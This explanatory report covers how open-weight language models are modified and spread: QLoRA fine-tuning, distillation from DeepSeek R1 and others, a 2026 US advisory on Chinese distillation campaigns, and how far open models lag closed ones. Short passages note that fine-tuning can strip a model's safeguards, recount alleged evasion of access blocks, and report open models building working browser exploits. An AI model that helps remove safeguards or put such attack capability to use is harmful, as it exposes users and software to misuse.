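| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| After fine-tuning, with forced extra reasoning | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

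The AIME has only 30 problems. The model solved 8 before fine-tuning, 15 after it, and 17 with extra reasoning, and a difference of two problems is weak evidence that the extra reasoning helped. The gain leveled off after the program blocked the end marker about six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. More inference alone did not explain the improvement, because the original model could not match the fine-tuned one even when its answer was chosen by a vote among 64 attempts.

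The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial further gain, and training on 1,000 chosen by only one of those criteria gave much worse results. Only about 54 percent of the selected solutions were correct, so the examples probably did more to teach the model to work at length and check itself than to teach it new mathematics.

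*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from s1 that the ability to reason is already latent in the pre-trained weights. If so, a developer who tests a model only as it will be published can miss much of what a little further training would bring out. A model that has already had extensive reasoning training has less room for such gains.

### Fine-tuning a compressed model

Fine-tuning every weight takes far more memory than running the model. For LLaMA 65B, the usual method needs more than 780 GB. That matches about 12 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and eight for running averages that steady the changes. Few people outside companies and universities have a machine with that much memory.

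Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, reduced the requirement to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single professional graphics card. They combined 4-bit quantization with LoRA, the method behind Stable Diffusion's small adapter files:

1. The program stores the original weights in 4 bits and freezes them.
2. It adds small LoRA tables in 16 bits to every layer.
3. For each calculation, it temporarily converts the 4-bit weights it needs back to 16 bits.
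4. It sends the error signal back through the frozen weights but changes only the LoRA tables.

The original weights never change, so the program has to keep running averages only for the small tables. Training can also partly compensate for the rounding error. In tests on smaller models, QLoRA matched ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning.

The 4-bit format differs from the one in the worked example of quantization. Trained weights cluster around zero in a bell curve, so Dettmers and colleagues placed the format's 16 values close together near zero and farther apart at the extremes. They also quantized the scales, which saved another 0.37 bits per parameter, or about 3 GB for the 65B model.

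Their largest model, Guanaco 65B, took 24 hours to train on one card. On a set of chat questions graded by GPT-4, it reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score. The 33B version took less than 12 hours on a consumer card and reached 97.8 percent. Dettmers and colleagues warned that such chat tests did not reliably measure a model's overall ability, and that a high score on them did not imply a high score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge.

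QLoRA lowers the memory needed for fine-tuning, but it does little to reduce the arithmetic, because every training token still has to pass through the whole model. The compressed model also has to fit in memory, which rules out fine-tuning a model as large as Kimi K3 on a single card. For models that do fit, quantization makes both fine-tuning and inference possible on modest hardware. Fine-tuning can add or remove many kinds of behavior, and it can remove a model's safeguards.

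### Coding agents built on published weights

By 2026, outsiders were also training published models to work as coding agents. *SERA* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, presents an agent with 32 billion parameters that solved 49.5 percent of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and 54.2 percent when it could process twice as much text at once. Generating the training data and training the model cost $2,000 in total. Adapting an agent to a particular software project cost about $1,300. Ai2 estimates that its method matched the performance of two earlier methods at 1/26 and 1/57 of their cost, so the price of such changes can fall quickly too.

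Better scaffolding alone has given mixed results. METR (2024), an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied how much further effort could improve agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's additional training raised scores by 26 percentage points, while METR's modest changes to the agents brought no significant gain. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialized harnesses with METR's simpler ones and found that the specialized harnesses did not help Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 complete longer tasks. Fixing a badly matched harness can help a great deal, as Mavrin found with gpt-oss, but replacing an adequate harness with an elaborate one may add little. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out that scaffolds have become much more complex since the 2023 survey, so the survey's figure of 10 for the LATS agent may not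 apply to current scaffolds.

The largest changes came from a well-funded company. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters. It first continued pre-training on a large amount of code. Then it used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, in the same harness its customers use. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives these scores:

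| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5 as reported by its developer | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 63.9. But Cursor built that test from its own engineers' work and trained the model for the same kind of task. On SWE-bench Multilingual, nearly all of Composer 2's apparent gain over Kimi disappears if we use the score Moonshot AI reported for Kimi. The best evidence of a real improvement comes from Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, where Composer 2 scored about 11 points higher than Moonshot AI's figure for Kimi.

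Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do with enough attempts. If so, someone willing to pay for many attempts would gain little from the training, and the model's peak capability would barely change. Cursor tested this by measuring both the average score and the share of tasks solved in at least one of several attempts. Both rose during training, which suggests that the model learned to solve some problems it previously could not solve within that number of attempts.

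Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports a Cursor vice president's estimate that only a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from Kimi. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Kimi's original training, whereas the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey usually took 1 percent or less of the original.

Two months after the report on Composer 2, Cursor again improved the published weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training with 25 times as many synthetic tasks, such as restoring a feature that an agent had deleted from a working program. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the new version ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Moonshot AI had released nothing new for this version. The improvement came from Cursor's data, training methods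 and computing power, which a test of Kimi K2.5 at release could not have measured.

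## Distillation: training small models on the outputs of large ones

Muennighoff and colleagues used distillation on a small scale when they trained a model on Gemini's worked solutions. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The student is usually smaller, so it runs on cheaper hardware. Developers distill their own models, companies distill their rivals' models, and volunteers distill models they can download. The methods each group can use depend on how much of the teacher's output they can see.

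### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A model gives a score to every possible answer, such as the next token or the name of the object in a picture, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the correct answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative too. A good image model given a picture of a BMW assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than that of "carrot". A small model trained to copy these ratios learns which things resemble each other.

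Numbers this close to zero have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues divided all the scores by a temperature, T, before converting them:

probability of an answer = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all answers

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities without changing their order. Suppose the scores are 8, 4 and 0:

| Temperature | Car (8) | Garbage truck (4) | Carrot (0) |
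|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

Training then takes three steps:

1. The teacher processes an example, and the program records its probabilities at temperature T.
2. The student processes the same example at the same temperature.
3. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss.

loss = a × T² × H(teacher, student at T) + (1 − a) × H(correct answer, student at 1)

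H is the cross-entropy, −Σ p × log q, where p is the target probability and q is the student's. For a given p, it is smallest when q equals p. A high temperature weakens the first term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T², and multiplying the term by T² restores it. Hinton and colleagues got their best results when they gave most of the weighting to the teacher's term.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the method on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large network's probabilities, it made 74. In another test, the smaller network's training images included no 3s. With one setting corrected, it still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s it was tested on, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits had shown how much each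 image resembled a 3.

This method requires the teacher's probabilities. A developer has them for its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model, but a company that sells access to a private model can withhold them and return only text. In 2019 Hugging Face distilled BERT, a language model that Google had published, into DistilBERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT.

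### Training on written answers

Text alone is enough for the other method. Someone collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest:

loss = −average of log(student's probability for the teacher's next token)

Training a student model on text written by a teacher model is ordinary fine-tuning. The student trains on one chosen token at each position instead of the teacher's full set of probabilities, so each example carries less information. However, a program can check finished answers and remove many of the teacher's mistakes.

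Distillation can be cheap. Ten days after LLaMA leaked, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) reported in *Alpaca* that they had fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 52,000 demonstrations from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $600. In a preliminary evaluation, the resulting model followed single instructions about as well as text-davinci-003. Similar projects followed, and some reported near parity with ChatGPT.

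Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best student model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, general subjects and programming, the student models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned to imitate ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors.

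Imitation worked far better when it targeted a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about Wikipedia facts brought a student model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that better pre-training would improve open models more than further imitation would.

Less than two weeks later, Microsoft researchers gave a partial answer with Orca, a student model built on LLaMA 13B. They argued that earlier projects had used too few examples and had copied answers without the reasoning behind them. They collected about 5 million responses from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, instructing both models to explain each step. Orca scored 49.7 percent on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 48.9 for ChatGPT, 67.4 for GPT-4, and 23.3 for Vicuna, an earlier imitation model of the same size. Orca had evidently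 learned more than style from the large number of explanations, though it remained well behind GPT-4.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025 DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and six smaller students built on open-weight Qwen and Llama models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the students' training data included about 600,000 reasoning examples, for which DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The table compares three of the students with R1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

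| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics but far lower in science and programming. These results fit the training data, which was nearly half mathematics and only about 1 percent science. Size also matters, because a model this small can store few facts.

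The 32B results separate the effect of the teacher from that of the base model. DeepSeek trained one version without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, about as many as for R1-Zero. This version scored 25.6 points lower in mathematics than the student trained on R1's 800,000 examples. A small model rarely finds good solutions to hard problems by itself, but the student could learn from solutions R1 had already found.

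These results contradict the 2023 findings less than they seem to. DeepSeek used about 29 times as many tokens as Gudibande and colleagues' largest set, checked many of the answers, and started from base models with far more pre-training than LLaMA. The gains were also greatest on the tasks that made up most of the training set, as Gudibande and colleagues would have expected.

Distillation greatly reduced the hardware requirement. R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up 671 GB in the 8-bit format DeepSeek published. The 32B student takes up about 20 GB at 4.9 bits per weight and fits on a single gaming graphics card.

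### The compute for one student

DeepSeek published almost everything needed to estimate the compute behind the 32B student. Its 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and it went through them two to three times. Qwen2.5-32B has about 32.5 billion parameters. If Qwen splits the text into about as many tokens as DeepSeek's own model does, two passes took

6 × 32.5 billion parameters × 4.3 billion tokens × 2 ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

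Three passes took 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Alibaba had pre-trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens, which took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula. Distillation therefore added between 0.05 and 0.07 percent to the pre-training compute.

This would take 940 to 1,400 chip-hours on Nvidia H800 chips running at half their peak speed, or less than $3,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Creating the examples cost more, about 5,000 chip-hours or $10,000.

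The student's compute figure doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. The teacher R1 was built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 |
| Pre-training the student's base model | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training the teacher's base model | 3.3 × 10^24 |
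| Training R1 by reinforcement learning and creating the examples | up to 2.6 × 10^23 |

The last figure assumes that the chips ran at half of peak speed for 147,000 chip-hours. It is probably too high, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text. Including the teacher's compute doubles the student's total to about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

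Leaving out the teacher's compute can matter much more when the teacher is very large. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which had learned from a larger model called Behemoth. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters per token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. Meta described Behemoth as using 288 billion parameters per token and more than 30 trillion tokens, which gives at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. The two models trained together, so Maverick did not learn from a finished Behemoth, but Maverick's figure still excludes the compute used to train Behemoth.

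Epoch AI divides the compute used in distillation into three parts: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its outputs. Regulators usually count only the first, although the EU also counts the generation of synthetic data. Adding the teacher's full training to every student's total would count the same operations repeatedly, since one teacher can have thousands of students.

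### What volunteers did with R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use its output to train other models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by the time *Nature* published the research. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he was most surprised that about 800,000 good samples could turn other models into reasoning models. He added that anyone could now use R1 to generate such samples.

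Other groups soon improved on DeepSeek's students. In June 2025 the OpenThoughts project, a collaboration of university and industry researchers, released a 7-billion-parameter student trained on 1.2 million examples. It scored 53 percent on the 2025 AIME, 15 points more than DeepSeek's student of the same size. Its teacher was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which produced better training examples than R1, even though R1 had higher test scores. In 2026 Ai2 used a larger open-weight model to generate the training data for SERA, its $2,000 coding agent.

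None of DeepSeek's six students matched R1 in mathematics, science or programming. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that a student can equal or beat its teacher if it has the same capacity, but most students are much smaller. Training only on checked answers, or on the best answers of several teachers, can also make a student better than any one teacher on some tasks. Larger gains usually come from adding another method. Researchers at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to raise the AIME score of DeepSeek's 1.5B student from about 29 to 43 percent for roughly $4,500.

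When the teacher's weights are public, distillation mainly gives more people access to an ability that was already available. Distilling a private model into an open one has a larger effect, because it puts some of the private model's abilities into weights that nobody can withdraw and that the original company's filters don't cover. This kind of distillation became the subject of a dispute between the United States and China in 2026.

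### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy.

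The advisory alleges that the companies got around regional blocks by sending requests through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and by sharing bulk subscriptions among teams of developers. It also alleges that they tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than answers alone. The most serious claim about a current open-weight model is that Moonshot AI took significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

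Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, so much of the dispute concerns broken contracts and disguised access. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, found that some of the work was done openly. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original research. An earlier Reuters investigation, AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), reported that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's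 models.

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A year before the advisory, DeepSeek wrote in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that it had pre-trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added OpenAI's output. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's statement covers pre-training, while the advisory is mostly about data for later stages of training.

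### How much distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The volume of text fits either view. Billions of tokens are tiny next to the 14.8 trillion in DeepSeek's pre-training, so the companies still had to build strong base models with their own chips. But the small models trained on R1's outputs improved greatly with only 4.3 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for output from Claude Sonnet 4, that much text would cost about $65,000. The agencies call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true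 cost of distilled data. At that price, buying the text would have added little to DeepSeek's costs, and most of its savings would have come from not paying for the research and computing behind the American models.

Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. Its list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. R1 had been public since January, so these two models could have contributed only to later versions, and the advisory does not identify any.

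R1-Zero is also evidence against the strongest version of the American claim, because it learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without worked examples from any teacher model. Its base model may have learned some reasoning from OpenAI answers on the web, but the company clearly had an effective method of its own. The best test would be to train the same base model with and without the American data and compare the results. Neither government nor any of the six companies has published such a comparison.

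The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would make worse training data, but would also mislead honest customers suspected by mistake. The possible stakes are clearest in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in that field, and the advisory accuses Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. If that data contributed to GLM-5.3's skill, distillation helped put that skill into public weights even though OpenAI kept its own weights private.

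## How soon frontier abilities reach ordinary hardware, and who brings them there

In computer security, GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model, trails the best closed models by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI. Researchers measure this lag from the date a closed model first reaches a given level to the date an open-weight model matches it. The lag is longer on home computers, because the most capable open-weight models are too large to run on them.

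### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared models that fit on one gaming card with the frontier, the best models of any kind. It first worked out how large a model each card could hold, allowing 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GiB for other software. Nvidia's RTX 4090 could hold about 27 billion parameters, and the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, about 40 billion. Epoch AI then fitted one straight line to the best scores over time among models that fit on a card and another to the best scores overall, and measured the average distance between the lines.

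| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent.

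The memory estimate is optimistic for long texts. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch AI calculates that the cache would then take 15 GiB. That leaves room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters, so EXAONE 4.0 would not fit unless some of its layers stayed in system memory.

Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Training on problems that resemble a public test can raise a small model's score on it without adding much general knowledge. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, one point above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan-4B scored 52 percent, far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 77 percent and barely above the score of a Claude model from 2023.

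### The best open-weight models

Counting open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months behind the best closed models between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For about seven weeks in 2024 there was no lag, because Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model on that index until OpenAI released o1-mini.

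Epoch AI repeated the measurement for January to May 2026 with a slightly different method. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

Tests with unpublished questions show a longer lag. A 2026 analysis of 17 tests measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached, usually at intervals of five percentage points. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open models may train more heavily for public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Part of the difference could also come from how researchers run private tests. To keep the questions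 secret, they often use outside hosting companies, whose software may run an open model slightly worse than its developer's would.

The same analysis found that the lag had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about open models. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model in each. The time roughly halved from one era to the next, to 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 to 6 months for agents. Three eras are little evidence for a trend, and most of the tests were public. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

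Results for a single model also vary with the test. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in June 2026, and it was tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index.

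| Test of GLM-5.2 | Tester | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

In the network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. This suggests a longer lag on long tasks, although AISI considers the evidence weaker because it has fewer simulated networks to test on than short tasks. Both lags are at or below the low end of the 6 to 10 months AISI measured in 2025. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable in computer security than the strongest closed American models.

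### New models, better chips and work on existing weights

Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores help separate the causes because several of the models have about 32 billion parameters and need roughly the same hardware.

| Date | Model | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B | Newly trained by Alibaba | 47.0% |
| January 2025 | R1-distilled Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5, further trained by DeepSeek | 62.0% |
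| February 2025 | s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5, further trained by Muennighoff and colleagues | 63.6% |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 32B | Newly trained by Alibaba | 66.8% |
| July 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 32B | Newly trained by LG | 74.0% |

Further training raised Qwen2.5's score by almost 17 points within five months. By July, newly trained models scored another 10 points higher. Both steps depended on well-funded developers, since even the further training used reasoning text written by much larger models.

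The increase in memory from 24 GB on the RTX 4090 to 32 GB on the RTX 5090 raised the maximum model size Epoch AI considers from 27 to 40 billion parameters.

Quantization shortened the lag between the closed frontier and models that fit on a consumer graphics card by roughly three months, as measured on GPQA Diamond. At 16 bits per weight, an RTX 5090 would hold only about 11 billion parameters under Epoch AI's assumptions. The best model in Epoch's data that would fit, LG's EXAONE Deep 7.8B, scored 62.6 percent, about the same as the closed frontier in September 2024. With 4-bit weights, the same card could hold EXAONE 4.0, which was close to the frontier of December 2024. A similar comparison on MMLU-Pro gives a reduction of about seven months. Both estimates assume that the 4-bit copies score as well as the originals, which slightly overstates the benefit of quantization.

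Moving to 4-bit weights was a one-time gain. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit weights for the whole period, so the steady rise in its scores came from new models, further training and larger graphics cards.

### How much cheaper the same ability becomes

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token any provider charged at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year.

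They then tried to isolate technical progress. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score from open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 per year. Chips of a given performance became about 30 percent cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43:

4.6 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 3.2 per year

The 90 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8. This estimate covers only models that offered the best value when they appeared. With the same correction for chips, the price of a given score did not measurably fall across the full set of open-weight models in the data.

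Gundlach and colleagues call the remaining factor algorithmic progress, but it includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as well as faster software. Much of this progress happens before release. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute. They do this by training a smaller model on more text, as Meta did with LLaMA 7B. Epoch AI found that training text per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold each year since 2022.

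Gains in energy efficiency have a similar mixture of causes. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested the best local model and chip of each year on more than a million questions. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, which they divide into a factor of 3.1 for better models and 1.7 for better chips. The model factor is the rise in correct answers from 23 to 71 percent when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replaced an older Mistral model, so it does not measure better software for existing weights.

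To measure optimization alone, researchers would have to run the same weights on the same chip with each successive version of the software. LLaMA 7B is the closest example to this, because optimization alone cut its memory requirement fivefold in March 2023. But that drop happened once, within two weeks, so it cannot be used to calculate an annual rate.

The price data cannot supply that rate either, because the share of the threefold annual fall that comes from optimizing existing weights is unknown. Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model whose price changed after launch, and some open models became more expensive when cheap providers stopped hosting them.

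### Wider access and a moving frontier

Cheaper AI does not necessarily help small groups catch up with the largest developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the largest developers also move ahead.

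Suppose an ability costs $500 million to train at first, and the cost falls tenfold each year. A company with $100 million can afford it after one year, a firm with $10 million after two, and a small group with $100,000 after four. By then the company's $100 million buys as much training as $1 trillion would have bought at the start, so the company has probably found new abilities. The largest developers have also increased their budgets faster than others, which widens their lead.

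Gundlach and colleagues' data show a similar pattern in running costs. The price of achieving a given score fell, but the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer.

The largest developers' lead shrinks on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the largest developers can improve little while everyone else catches up. Everyday conversation may be approaching a similar ceiling. In Epoch AI's data, models that fit on a gaming graphics card gained 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for frontier models.

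In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, people can use only AI models they train themselves. Publishing weights removes this restriction. A small group can then use a sufficiently capable model as soon as someone releases one and the group can afford the hardware to run it.

### How long defenders have

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". During this period, defenders can use the more capable closed models to find and fix weaknesses. In computer security, AISI's results suggest that defenders have about 4 to 7 months before someone with a rented server can use a similar model without the developer's safeguards. For someone with a single gaming card, the general tests of 2025 suggest 6 to 12 months from the same starting point, or longer if small models' scores are inflated.

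Most of these measurements start at a closed model's release, although its developer may have known about the ability for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. That extra time helps outside defenders only if the developer warns them or gives them early access.

The lags are also averages of past cases. In April 2026, AISI recorded unusually large jumps in hacking ability from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. It made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. At list prices, an attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but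 an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

A few months may be enough to fix a known software flaw, provided the fix reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The browser's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

Other defences take much longer to build. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, so that access to a capable model is not enough to make a dangerous pathogen. They also warn that in biology, even a better model may not help defenders find a cure in time. New laws can take even longer. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps took effect more than four years after Stable Diffusion's release.

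## How laws count compute and later modifications

Laws on the most powerful AI models usually start from training compute, unlike the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which depends on what a system produces. Lawmakers who use compute have to decide which operations to count and who is responsible once someone else has changed the model. The EU and California both count fine-tuning by the model's own developer toward that developer's total, but not later training by third parties. Very few third parties train a model enough to take on duties themselves.

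### What the EU counts

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", a category meant for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

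A provider can try to show that its model does not belong in the class, but the European Commission's guidelines rule out arguments based on safeguards the provider has added. This is sensible for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards.

Recital 111, a passage in the Act's preamble, counts the computation that goes into improving a model before deployment. It names pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The guidelines add detail:

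| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's weights | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including answers the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
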